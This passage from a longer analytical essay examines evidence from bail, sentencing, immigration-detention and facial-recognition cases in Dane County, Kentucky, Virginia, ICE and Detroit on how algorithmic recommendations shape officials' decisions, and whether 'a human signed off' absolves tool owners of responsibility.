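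An effect of 5.6 points is small next to 75.5% but not trivial. The trial's first year had about 2,200 eligible hearings. If the effect was the same in all of them, giving the court a printout at every hearing would have changed the type of bail for at least about 120 people.

### Shifts that cancel out

The printout could have changed more than 5.6% of decisions, because 5.6 points is a net figure. Each case has one recommendation and two possible decisions, so any change is either toward the recommendation or away from it. Agreement rises by 5.6 points if the printout moves 5.6% of decisions toward the recommendation and none away. It rises by the same amount if the printout moves 10% toward and 4.4% away, which changes 14.4% of decisions. Arithmetically, the table is compatible with changes in up to about 51% of cases. That extreme is not believable, but the trial data alone establish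 only the 5.6% minimum.

Hanson's way of reading the printout shows how seeing a recommendation could lead someone to depart from it. Suppose the tool recommends cash bail for a man who, according to the prosecutor, has missed several court dates. Hanson would set cash bail without the printout, but he sees from it that the man hasn't missed a date in the past two years. He cares about that, so he orders a signature bond instead. The printout has changed his decision and lowered the agreement rate.

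Effects on severity can cancel out too. Showing the printout barely changed the overall share of people who got cash bail, which was 25.2% without it and 25.6% with it. But it lowered the share getting cash bail from 14.9% to 11.4% where the tool recommended a signature bond, and raised it from 43.3% to 51.6% where the tool recommended cash bail. Greiner and colleagues found the same pattern in the scores. When the commissioner had the printout, people who scored 2 for new crime got signature bonds more often, and people who scored 4, 5 or 6 got them less often.

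*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the first published analysis of these data, reported that the printout had little average effect on the commissioner's decisions. It also reported hints that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men who posed a higher risk. This evidence is weak because only 400 of the 1,891 people were women, but it suggests another way an average near zero could hide real changes.

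### People who scored 5 for new crime

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for the whole trial. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, for example, signature bonds fell from 58% without the printout to 45% with it, while cash bail of $500 or less rose from 19% to 30%. Higher cash bail went from 23% to 25%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

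These figures also say something about the people who got cash bail. Take 100 people with a score of 5. Without the printout, 42 of them get cash bail, and with it, 55 do. Some would get cash bail either way; call their number *a*. Let *b* be the number who get it only if the commissioner sees the printout, and *c* the number who get it only if he doesn't. Then:

- *a* + *b* = 55
- *a* + *c* = 42
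- so *b* = 13 + *c*

Since *c* can't be negative, *b* is at least 13. So at least 13 of the 55 people who got cash bail with the printout, about 24%, would not have got cash bail without it.

The figure is exactly 24% only if *c* is zero, meaning the printout spared no one in this group cash bail. This is the most favorable assumption for the sign-off defense. If the printout spared five people, it must have led to cash bail for 18 others, or 33% of the 55.

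Even the minimum is an estimate from a sample, and it applies only to a score of 5. It also measures the effect of the whole printout. Greiner and colleagues noticed that people with the violence flag got fewer signature bonds when Hanson had the printout, although he said he paid the flag little attention. They suggest that these people probably had long criminal histories, which the printout showed more clearly than the other papers did. A vendor could therefore say that the list of past offenses, rather than the score, made the difference, and the trial can't rule that out.

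### Why the trial cannot identify them

Every hearing took place once, either with the printout or without it. This matters because, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, researchers can rerun an algorithm on an old case to see what it would have recommended, but they can't do the same with a person who has already decided with its help.

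Suppose two men score 5, the commissioner sees both printouts, and each man gets bail of $400. Without the printout, one might have been released on a signature bond, while the other would still have got $400 bail. The trial would record both cases identically, but the men's files might help to tell them apart. If one had a pending felony case and three recent missed court dates, he would probably have got cash bail anyway. If everything else in the other man's file favored release, the printout is a more likely cause of his cash bail. The trial adds only a starting estimate of how likely the printout was to have changed the decision.

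This matters if one of them sues, because civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. The 24% is only the minimum probability that the printout made the difference, and the same figures are mathematically consistent with any probability up to 100%. So although 24% is well short of the civil standard, the trial by itself can neither prove nor defeat the man's claim.

Hanson called the tool "the best tool I have" and thought it had improved his decisions, but his impression could not settle whether it had. When Greiner asked him in December 2019, before there were any results to share, Hanson said he would be "astonished" if the printout turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crime or time in jail.

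### From a bail decision to a harm

The final results largely matched the scenario in Greiner's question. Of the people whose cases included a printout, 28% had at least one new offense on record before their case ended, compared with 27% of the others. Danser and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in this rate, violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or their measures of racial fairness.

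More cash bail for high scorers didn't lead to more days in jail. A bail order doesn't determine how long someone stays there. Some people pay and leave, and some with signature bonds remain because of an immigration hold or another case. Much of the added bail for people who scored 5 was $500 or less, which some could presumably afford. The average for everyone would also hardly change if the printout led to longer stays for some high scorers and shorter stays for some low scorers.

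Danser and colleagues offer two best guesses for the lack of effect on crime and missed court dates. First, the scores did not separate people well, since those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Second, bail seems to have deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would behave differently depending on the type of bail, and that the rest would either get into trouble or stay out of it regardless.

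They conclude that the tool "simply had no effect" on these outcomes and caused no harm. That goes further than the evidence. The interim data were consistent with the printout shortening the average time in jail by ten days or lengthening it by almost three. The full trial had far more cases and should be more precise, but a result that isn't statistically significant could still hide small effects, or harms to some people offset by benefits to others. The main outcomes also did not include the money that people had to find for bail. If bail deterred almost nobody, those who had to pay because of the printout lost the use of that money for little or no public benefit.

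The sign-off defense therefore leaves two causal steps to prove. The trial gives good evidence that the printout changed some bail decisions, but it doesn't show that those changes led to more time in jail. A man who spent two weeks in jail because he couldn't raise $400 was harmed by the decision, and if he would otherwise have got a signature bond, the printout was also a cause of that harm. An unchanged average doesn't rule out such cases, but it does mean that nobody can use the trial to say how many there were.

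### Whether the commissioner's decisions improved

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether the printout made decisions more accurate. They counted a decision as correct if the commissioner gave a signature bond to someone who would stay out of trouble on one, or cash bail to someone who would not. Nobody knows how people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but the random split still makes it possible to compare the two halves. Since the halves are alike, they should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble. If one half has more of these people out on signature bonds, it must have given unnecessary cash bail to correspondingly fewer.

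The analysis found no significant improvement when the commissioner was shown the score, and the reason was not that he had overridden better recommendations. Had he followed every recommendation, he would have set cash bail in 35% of the cases where he saw one, rather than 26%, and the analysis suggests that much of the extra bail would have been unnecessary. He was usually more lenient when he overrode the tool. In 162 of his 232 departures, he set a signature bond where it had recommended cash bail.

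So the commissioner's review was real. He had the authority to disagree with the tool, had other information, and disagreed often, even with only a few minutes for each person. He is responsible for the bail he set, whether or not the printout influenced him. The supervision levels are different because the county had arranged for the tool's recommendation to take effect without anyone reviewing it, and the county is responsible for that arrangement.

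### How the trial compares with other research

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on risk tools in criminal courts and conclude that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. In one laboratory experiment, participants who saw algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. An earlier review of 22 observational studies found that courts locked up somewhat fewer people after adopting risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also note that judges often override the tools, and see no evidence of over-reliance.

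Their overall conclusion fits the 5.6 points in Dane County, and it counts against the idea that judges simply do what a risk tool recommends. But they make the trial look more reassuring than it is. They call it a null result, which is true of the accuracy of the decisions but not of the decisions themselves. They also write that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' figures, 70% is the agreement rate for cases where the commissioner *didn't* see the recommendation, so he can't have been following it.

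Frequent overrides don't rule out over-reliance. The commissioner disagreed with the recommendations in 25% of cases when he saw them and 30% when he didn't, but seeing them did not make his decisions measurably more accurate. The recommendations may have caused about as many mistakes as they prevented.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature exhaustively for their review, and the better studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States. The trial took place in one county that was keen to learn from it, and most of the evidence concerns one commissioner who distrusted the recommendation. A colleague who trusted it more might have followed it more often. The tool simply added up points for a few facts, most of which the commissioner could find elsewhere. A system that used information he couldn't check might have influenced him more, or he might have trusted it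 less.

The trial may also underestimate the tool's influence. Hanson said that as he got used to the printouts, he became better at guessing what they would have shown in the cases without one. If those guesses affected his decisions, the tool influenced both halves of the trial, and the difference between them is smaller than its full effect. Imai and colleagues found no sign that showing the printout in one case affected decisions in others, but a gradual change in how he thought about risk could be hard to detect. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the scores, because every printout had both. Evidence from Kentucky and Virginia is more useful for separating them.

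## Kentucky and Virginia: what an explicit recommendation adds

The Dane County trial could not change the recommendation alone, but a Kentucky law came close to doing so by accident. Kentucky judges already had access to a risk level for each person whose bail they set. In June 2011, the law added a recommendation without changing how officials calculated the risk levels. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, uses this change to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone.

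A prediction ranks people by risk. A recommendation also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the same ranking is compatible with many cutoffs. Kentucky's tool put 90% of cases in the low and moderate groups, but before the law took effect, judges released people without money bail in only 32% of cases. A recommendation that matched judges' existing practice would have covered people with fewer than 4 points. The legislature, which wanted to shrink the jail population, set the cutoff at 14.

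### Twelve questions and a phone call

The Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment was a list of twelve yes-or-no questions, reproduced in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025). A pending case added seven points, for example, and an old conviction for escape added three. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within a day of an arrested person arriving at the jail, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the person and the alleged offense. The officer could mention the risk level but did not give the points. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the person would have to put up money to get out.

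That choice can matter a great deal. In a 2018 case that McKay describes, a Kentucky judge set bail of $7,500 for Keith White, who couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

The law took effect on June 8, 2011. It recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and recommended nothing for people at high risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but telling the officer a couple of words, such as "flight risk", was enough.

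### Before and after, and on either side of the line

Albright's data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. She first followed the risk groups over time. Among people at low and moderate risk, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, with increases at every score from 0 to 13. People at high risk did not benefit, as they probably would have if something else had made Kentucky's judges more lenient that summer. Albright left out offenses for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because the mix of people reaching the judges would otherwise have changed.

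Albright also compared people close to the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the person with 13 points had a recommendation in their favor. People with 13 points also had a milder label and were less likely to have a prior felony conviction. Because those two differences also existed before the law, she measured how much more often people just below the line got bail without money before and after the law, then subtracted the first gap from the second.

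| Line between risk levels | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (13 or 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate (5 or 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges gave bail without money to 16% of people who scored 14 points, so an extra 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%.

### Judges who had ignored the risk levels

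Part of the 6.2 points may come from the risk levels rather than the recommendation. Before the law, the officer and the judge could leave the risk level out of their conversation. Afterwards they had to discuss it, so some judges may have started using the levels and the recommendation at the same time.

The lower line in the table helps to estimate in how many cases judges were already using the levels before they had to. People on both sides of the line got the same recommendation after the law and none before it, so the gap there reflects only how judges responded to the label. The gap was 7.9 points before every judge had to consider the levels and 9.9 points afterward. Dividing 7.9 by 9.9 gives 0.80, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases.

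Let *R* be the effect of the recommendation and *L* the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high", both in percentage points.

- The label was new in 20% of cases, so 6.2 = *R* + 0.20 × *L*.
- Before the law, the gap of 6.5 points consisted of 0.80 × *L* plus whatever the difference in felony records contributed. That contribution can't be negative if a felony record only makes judges stricter, so *L* is at most 6.5 ÷ 0.80, or 8.1.
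- *R* is therefore at least 6.2 − 0.20 × 8.1, or 4.6, and at most 6.2.

This is how Albright reaches her main result, that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for people near the line.

The range does not allow for sampling error, and the 80% figure is its weakest part. It depends on less than three months of data from before the law, and the gaps of 7.9 and 9.9 points are too close to tell apart statistically. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same arithmetic would put the lower end at about zero.

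Another of Albright's checks, on people arrested for misdemeanors who had no points, makes this less worrying. A judge learns almost nothing from hearing that such a person is low risk, yet the share who got bail without money rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. The recommendation very probably had an effect of its own, though its size near the line is less certain than the range suggests.

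### Who takes the blame

Albright proposes that the recommendation changed the consequences judges would face for a mistake. If judges used it only as information about risk, it should not have affected the decisions of those who already knew the risk level.

A judge can go wrong by demanding money bail from someone who would have behaved well, or by not demanding it from someone who goes on to commit a crime. Only the second mistake is visible, since a defendant in jail can't show that he would have turned up for trial. In Albright's model, the judge compares the penalty she expects to bear from each choice. She bears one if she sets money bail and the person stays in jail, and a usually larger one if she releases the person without money bail and he gets into trouble.

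Suppose a judge thinks a man has a 20% chance of getting into trouble, and she would count the blame as a loss of 10 units. Releasing him without bail has an expected loss of 2 units. If she sets bail, there is a 50% chance that he stays in jail, which she counts as a loss of 3 units. The expected loss is then 1.5 units, so she sets bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. If he gets into trouble, she can say she followed the state's advice, and the blame falls to 5 units. Release now has an expected loss of 1 unit, so she releases him without bail, even though she still thinks his risk is 20%.

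The same reasoning can work against defendants. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain is more exposed to blame than one who had no recommendation. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man given low bail went on to kill. Those calls came partly because the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment. She also quotes a school therapist on how hard it is to let a child go when "this thing" has rated the child high risk.

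If recommendations work this way, the official who followed the recommendation blames the tool, while the tool's owner uses the sign-off defense to blame the official. Albright gives an example of the owner's defense. After researchers found racial bias in an algorithm that helped decide which patients got extra care, the company behind it replied that its recommendation was "just one of many data elements". The Kentucky judges also had plenty of other information, but the recommendation still changed their decisions.

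A judge's freedom to override a recommendation does not show that it had no influence, because under Albright's theory the recommendation influences how she uses that freedom. She knows that she can reject it but could face consequences for doing so. This differs from automation bias, because she may disagree with the output and follow it anyway. Showing her how the tool works would not remove the influence. She would still be responsible, since an official who understands the case and follows the tool to protect herself has made her own choice.

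The data fit this theory, but they record bail decisions, not judges' motives, and they fit other explanations too. Some judges may have thought they ought to respect the recommendation because it came from the legislature. Judges also had to give a spoken reason only when they disagreed with it. They may also have learned something from the recommendation. They knew that "moderate" was riskier than "low", but nobody had told them how risky it was, and they may have inferred from the law that it was not very risky. Albright's anecdotes don't show which explanation is right. One of them concerns New York judges who said in court that the law forced them to release people, so it describes a requirement rather than a recommendation.

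### More bail without money, few extra releases

Albright measures the type of bail. In a policy brief on the same reform, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) measured how many people were released before trial, and by that measure the change looks much smaller. Among people at low and moderate risk, the share released rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen to 100% if judges had followed every recommendation. Within a couple of years, the actual share was lower than before the reform.

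The two results are compatible. Many people who no longer had to pay could have found the money, so removing the payment did not change whether they were released. The law's instruction to issue citations for minor offenses may also have left judges with harder cases, in which case a simple count of releases would miss part of the effect.

Kentucky's median judge also overruled the recommendation in nearly two-thirds of cases, giving release without money to 37% of people at low or moderate risk, according to Stevenson and Doleac. Some judges almost never followed it, while others did so for more than 70% of these defendants. Release without money still rose from 31% to about 46% on Albright's figures, so about a third of the people who got it after the law did so because of the change. The override rate alone would therefore be a poor measure of the recommendation's effect. However, that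 third includes some effect of making judges hear the risk levels, and the figures don't show who would have stayed in jail otherwise.

### Virginia's checkbox

Virginia wanted to keep the least risky quarter of its drug, larceny and fraud offenders out of prison or jail, and its sentencing commission built a points-based tool to identify them. From July 2002, if an offender scored below a cut-off, the cover sheet of the sentencing papers had a ticked box beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A judge who wanted the score had to look through the pages behind the cover sheet.

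Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cut-off with offenders just above it. The two groups had similar ages, records and offenses, but those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. This shows that the form changed sentences. Unlike Albright's comparison, though, it can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction, because judges could also see from the tick that the tool rated the offender low risk.

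Even so, judges followed the advice in only 44% of the cases where the box was ticked, and the tool did not reduce incarceration overall. To see why, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the tool was introduced. Sentences had become about 7% shorter for the least risky fifth of eligible offenders, but about 10% longer for the riskiest fifth, because judges had treated a blank box as a reason to be stricter.

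This is a problem for the sign-off defense. Some offenders got longer sentences because the tool existed, even though it recommended nothing in their cases. A search for harmful recommendations would miss all of these offenders, and the commission could still truthfully say that the tool only ever recommended leniency and that a judge chose every sentence.

The form could also influence people other than the judge. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the prosecutor often negotiates the sentence. The risk assessment can be part of those negotiations. A judge could then approve a deal that the score had shaped and sincerely say that she gave the score no thought.

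Virginia had a separate tool for sex offenders, which could only raise the upper end of the recommended sentence. Offenders just above its first cut-off got sentences about 34% longer than those just below. Yet after the state introduced the tool, sentences for rape fell by about 24% overall. Stevenson and Doleac think that low scores protected judges from blame for shorter sentences. Several judges had told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have, and that they could point to a low score as a second opinion. This is Albright's mechanism, with some support from judges' testimony. The evidence for it is still modest, because sex offenses made up only 3% of the cases and the interviews did not test what influenced any particular sentence.

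Judges resisted the tool most clearly over young offenders. The tool added 13 points for being under 30 but only 9 for five or more earlier spells in prison or jail, though courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the tool arrived, offenders under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up relative to older ones. The increase would have been 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. Their discretion protected many young people from the tool, and the defense is right that this was real human judgment. In the final version of their study, published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges responded to the tool but systematically departed from it, and that it brought no detectable gain in public safety.

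### Frequent overrides in a bail court

The best evidence for the defense comes from a large mid-Atlantic city where judges have had a bail tool since the mid-2000s. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. If a judge released someone against the tool's advice and that person then committed a crime, it would be odd to blame the recommendation.

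These counts partly reflect what defendants could afford, because the study classes a person as released or detained by what happened to him, including whether he paid his bail. If the tool recommended release and the judge set bail of a few thousand dollars, the case counts as an override if the defendant couldn't raise the money and as agreement if he could.

The same judges also responded to the tool. When the risk score for new crime went from 5 to 6, the recommendation switched from release to detention, and the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points. Some of that drop may be due to the higher score rather than the recommendation. But it shows that a court can reject more than half of the recommendations to detain while the tool still influences many of its decisions.

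The overrides were mostly poor. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with what the tool would have achieved by releasing the same share of people. Because the city assigned judges to cases more or less at random, the researchers could use the more lenient judges' results to estimate how people detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than a coin flip. The other 10% beat the tool, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or finances. For most of these judges, the overrides support the claim that a person decided, but they also make the judge responsible for more of the mistakes.

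### The cost of disagreeing

Immigration officers have much less freedom than judges. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help officers decide whether to hold someone in custody. Until June 5, 2017, the tool could recommend release, recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. From that day it never recommended release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and after the change and found that releases fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

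Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but virtually never rejected a recommendation to detain. Afterwards they followed recommendations to detain almost as often as before, even though the tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release someone against the tool's recommendation. Hausman suggests that officers may have deferred so much more than judges do because they lack independence.

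ICE also changed the tool's flight-risk scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so the missing recommendation may not be the only reason releases fell. Albright notes the changed predictions, and Hausman says he can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the recommendations. Which change lowered releases hardly matters for the sign-off defense, because an officer approved each detention before and after June 5, and the change to the software still halved releases. ICE ordered that change and is responsible for its effect, whatever blame the officers share.

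Elections show how the same judge behaves when a mistake could hurt her more. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and the number of defendants who got into trouble changed little. This fits the idea that judges follow a tool to protect themselves from blame, since neither the tool nor its accuracy had changed. The pattern could also have a simpler explanation, because judges tend to be harsher as an election approaches, and a harsher judge will agree with more recommendations to detain even if she never looks at them.

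An explicit recommendation is not enough to keep a tool influential. Travis County, Texas, began scoring defendants on January 14, 2013, and Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared people booked into jail just before and just after that date. Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. In a 2018 version of the study, Sloan and colleagues explain that pretrial officers often added a recommendation to the score, so the effects faded even though the county had both. Virginia's judges also seemed to use their tool less over the years.

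How much officials defer to a tool seems to depend mostly on what happens to them when they disagree with it. At ICE, a supervisor could reverse the official's decision. A Kentucky judge could refuse a recommendation with a couple of words, but agreeing gave him the legislature's protection if the release went wrong. Officials defer less when a tool's scores conflict with their own sense of fairness, as when Virginia's judges were lenient with young offenders whom the tool rated high risk. No study has varied these conditions while holding the tool fixed, so this is an inference from a few places that also differ in other ways.

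## Detroit: face matches treated as leads only

Police use facial recognition to identify people, usually from security camera images. The software returns photos of people who look similar, and detectives have to find out whether any of them committed the crime. Detroit police have wrongly arrested at least three people after such searches: Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff.

A defendant at a bail hearing would face a judge with or without a risk tool, but Williams and Woodruff would not have been suspects without the software, because nothing else connected them with the crimes. Its output therefore clearly changed what happened to them. The remaining sign-off defense is that the match was only a lead, and that detectives, a witness, a prosecutor and a magistrate could each have stopped the arrest. The strength of that defense depends on what those people could check.

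### How a face search produces a suspect

The picture of the unknown person is called the probe image. The software converts the face in it into a numerical code and compares this with the codes for photos in a database, such as mug shots or driver's licenses. Each comparison gives a similarity score, and the photos with the highest scores form the candidate list. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in Woodruff's lawsuit, describes these steps. The right person may be anywhere on the list or missing from it. A Detroit police employee testified in another case that a search could return 10, 100 or 500 candidates.

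The software gives the top score to whoever in the database looks most like the probe image, but that person may still be unlikely to be the culprit. If the culprit's photo isn't in the database, every candidate the software returns is wrong. The search that led to Woodruff covered only arrest photos, and nobody knows whether Michigan police had ever arrested the woman they were looking for.

Larger databases also contain more lookalikes. Michigan's database held over five million arrest photos several years ago. If the software gave a stranger a high score only once in 100,000 comparisons, a search of five million photos would still turn up about 50 high-scoring strangers, along with at most one culprit.

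Face recognition makes more mistakes when a photo is blurred, poorly lit or taken at an odd angle, or when the person is wearing a hat. Many algorithms also make more mistakes on people with dark skin. The ACLU's lawyers cite federal tests in which some algorithms misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. The most accurate algorithms now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. All three people known to have been wrongfully arrested in Detroit after a face match are Black. People also find it harder to tell apart faces from racial groups other than their own, so the human check can be weak in the same cases as the software.

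That check starts with an examiner, who compares the faces by eye and either picks one candidate or rejects them all. In *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025), a presentation to the city's police oversight board, the Detroit Police Department called this comparison a "Human Centric Process" and noted that the FBI trains the department's examiners.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

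On October 2, 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The cameras filmed him from above and never caught his face clearly, but a salesperson had talked to him in good light for about 25 seconds. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives Williams's account of what followed, although city officials admitted many of the failings it alleges at a public meeting in July 2020.

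The Detroit police did nothing for five months. In March 2019 a detective chose a still from the video and sent it to a crime analyst, who forwarded it to the Michigan State Police. Detroit had no policy on face searches, so no one was required to check whether the image was good enough. Three days later the state police returned a report with one name, Robert Williams.

The search had matched the still to the photo on Williams's expired driver's license. His newer license photo, which the state also had, did not come up as a likely match. That was a reason for doubt, but the report left out the similarity score and the other candidates, and nobody in Detroit asked for them. The report carried a prominent warning that the match was only a lead and not probable cause, the reasonable grounds American police need for an arrest.

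Another detective, Donald Bussa, took over in May. He tried to show photos to the store's staff, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court. On July 30 he turned to a loss-prevention contractor who had seen the theft only on video. Bussa had put together six photos, including the one from Williams's current license. A colleague had already told the contractor that there was a facial recognition match. She compared the photos with a still from the video while Bussa stood nearby, and she picked Williams. She had no memory of the thief, so she was repeating the software's comparison with the same poor footage.

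Bussa then wrote a request for an arrest warrant. He reported that facial recognition had produced a "hit" and that the contractor had picked Williams, but did not mention that she had never seen the thief in person. None of Bussa's supervisors was in the office, so a sergeant who worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience approved the request. A prosecutor and a magistrate approved it in late August without having the video, relying on Bussa's account of the evidence.

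Police arrested Williams in his driveway on January 9, 2020, in front of his wife and two small daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When two investigators showed him the still, he held it up beside his face, and they realized he was not the man. They told him they had no authority to release him, and he spent about eight more hours in a cell. Williams had been driving home from work at the time of the theft, but Bussa had never checked his whereabouts.

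James Craig, then the police chief, called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". That was fair, since Bussa had months to work on the case and is responsible for what he left out of the warrant request. But the department had not trained him as a detective, and its approval system let a sergeant sign for a case he knew nothing about.

Bussa also handled Michael Oliver's case. Police ran a face recognition search on a still from a victim's phone video, put Oliver's picture in a lineup and got a warrant after the person viewing it picked him. They arrested him the day after the Williams lineup and held him for three days. Bussa's warrant request did not mention that Oliver has tattoos all over his arms, while the man in the video had none. Oliver's lawsuit was settled in August 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*.

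### The 2019 policy and Porcha Woodruff

Detroit adopted a fuller policy on September 19, 2019, less than a month after the magistrate approved the Williams warrant. Under it, a search result was "an investigative lead and IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION", and police had to establish any connection to the crime through "further investigation". The ACLU lawyer Wessler (2024) quotes this wording in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* as an example of a warning that is standard across the country. The policy also limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, and required a second analyst and a supervisor to review each lead.

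Craig and his deputy, James White, said the Williams arrest would not have happened under this policy. They were probably right, but mainly because the policy ruled out searches for shoplifters. Woodruff's case was a better test of the warning and the extra reviews.

On January 29, 2023, a gunman took a driver's car, phone and wallet. The driver thought a woman he had spent part of the day with was involved. The next day she returned his phone to a gas station, where a camera filmed her in a hat. According to the *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2025), the officer in charge sent stills from the video for a face search, which returned 73 candidates. An examiner chose Woodruff from these, a second analyst reviewed his choice, and a manager confirmed it.

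The next day the driver picked Woodruff from six photos. The officer looked up her criminal record and requested a warrant, which a captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved. The police had followed up the lead with an investigative step, so they could say they had met the requirement to investigate further.

Police arrested Woodruff on February 16, when she was eight months pregnant. The officer saw at once that Woodruff was not the woman in the video and told her superiors. The officer also tried to call the prosecutor and spoke to the magistrate, who said that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff left custody that evening and went to the hospital with contractions. The charges against her stayed in place until March 7.

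### Can an examiner reject a wrong candidate?

Three people in the crime intelligence unit had agreed on Woodruff, but the court record contains no evidence of how the examiner chose her from the 73. Experiments give some idea of how reliable such choices are.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), by David White and colleagues, tested people on matches suggested by software that screened passport applications for fraud. Participants saw a photo next to the most similar faces the software had found in a large passport database, and had to decide whether the same person was among them. Students made mistakes on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system at work did no better, but highly trained specialist examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than either group.

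An error in this experiment could mean missing the right person as well as choosing the wrong one, so the 50% figure does not mean that half of all leads point to innocent people. The ACLU cites that figure without mentioning how much better the specialists did. Given the specialists' results, training may have made Detroit's examiners more accurate than the students. The city's lawyers said that the FBI had trained both the examiner and the analyst who reviewed his choice, but the judge found no evidence of this in the exhibits they cited.

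The second and third reviews add less than they seem to if the reviewers know what the examiner decided. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw a label stating that a computer or another person had already judged the faces to be the same person or different people, and others saw no label. The labels shifted the ratings by about one step on the response scale. Labels from a person had as much effect as labels from a computer, although the volunteers trusted people less.

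Volunteers who saw labels were just as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but the labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces a match. The comparison with unlabeled pairs measures the labels' influence, which an agreement rate does not. The volunteers were not police examiners and nobody's liberty was at stake, so the effect in Detroit could be larger or smaller. But a colleague who hears that the examiner has settled on Woodruff may well accept a weaker resemblance than he would have on his own.

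### How a lineup repeats the software's mistake

After Woodruff sued, police leaders defended the software and blamed how police had handled the photo lineup, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The software had found a face like the one in the video, as it is meant to do. James White, by then the chief, acknowledged that police could "taint the photo lineup by presenting a person who looks most like the suspect".

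The ACLU replied that the false match had spoiled the lineup. White came close to conceding this in his remark. The lineup was at fault because it put a lookalike chosen by the software in front of the witness.

An ordinary lineup works because police usually suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his face, such as a phone record that places him near the crime. If he is innocent, he will look like the culprit only by chance, and the witness has no special reason to choose him over the other five people, known as fillers. A face search removes this protection because any innocent person it picks out will look more like the culprit than almost anyone else in the database. An officer then adds fillers by hand, and they will probably look less like the culprit than the innocent suspect does, so a witness who looks for the closest face will tend to pick the suspect.

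Philip Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, said police had in essence "used a computer to create a rigged lineup", according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Margaret Bull Kovera, a specialist in eyewitness identification who gave an expert opinion for Williams, thought he very probably looked more like the thief than any of the fillers did. The ACLU also cites a review of many experiments in which witnesses picked innocent suspects significantly more often when the fillers looked only moderately like the suspect.

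A made-up example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a police suspect has a 10% chance of being guilty (odds of 1 to 9), and witnesses pick guilty suspects 60% of the time.

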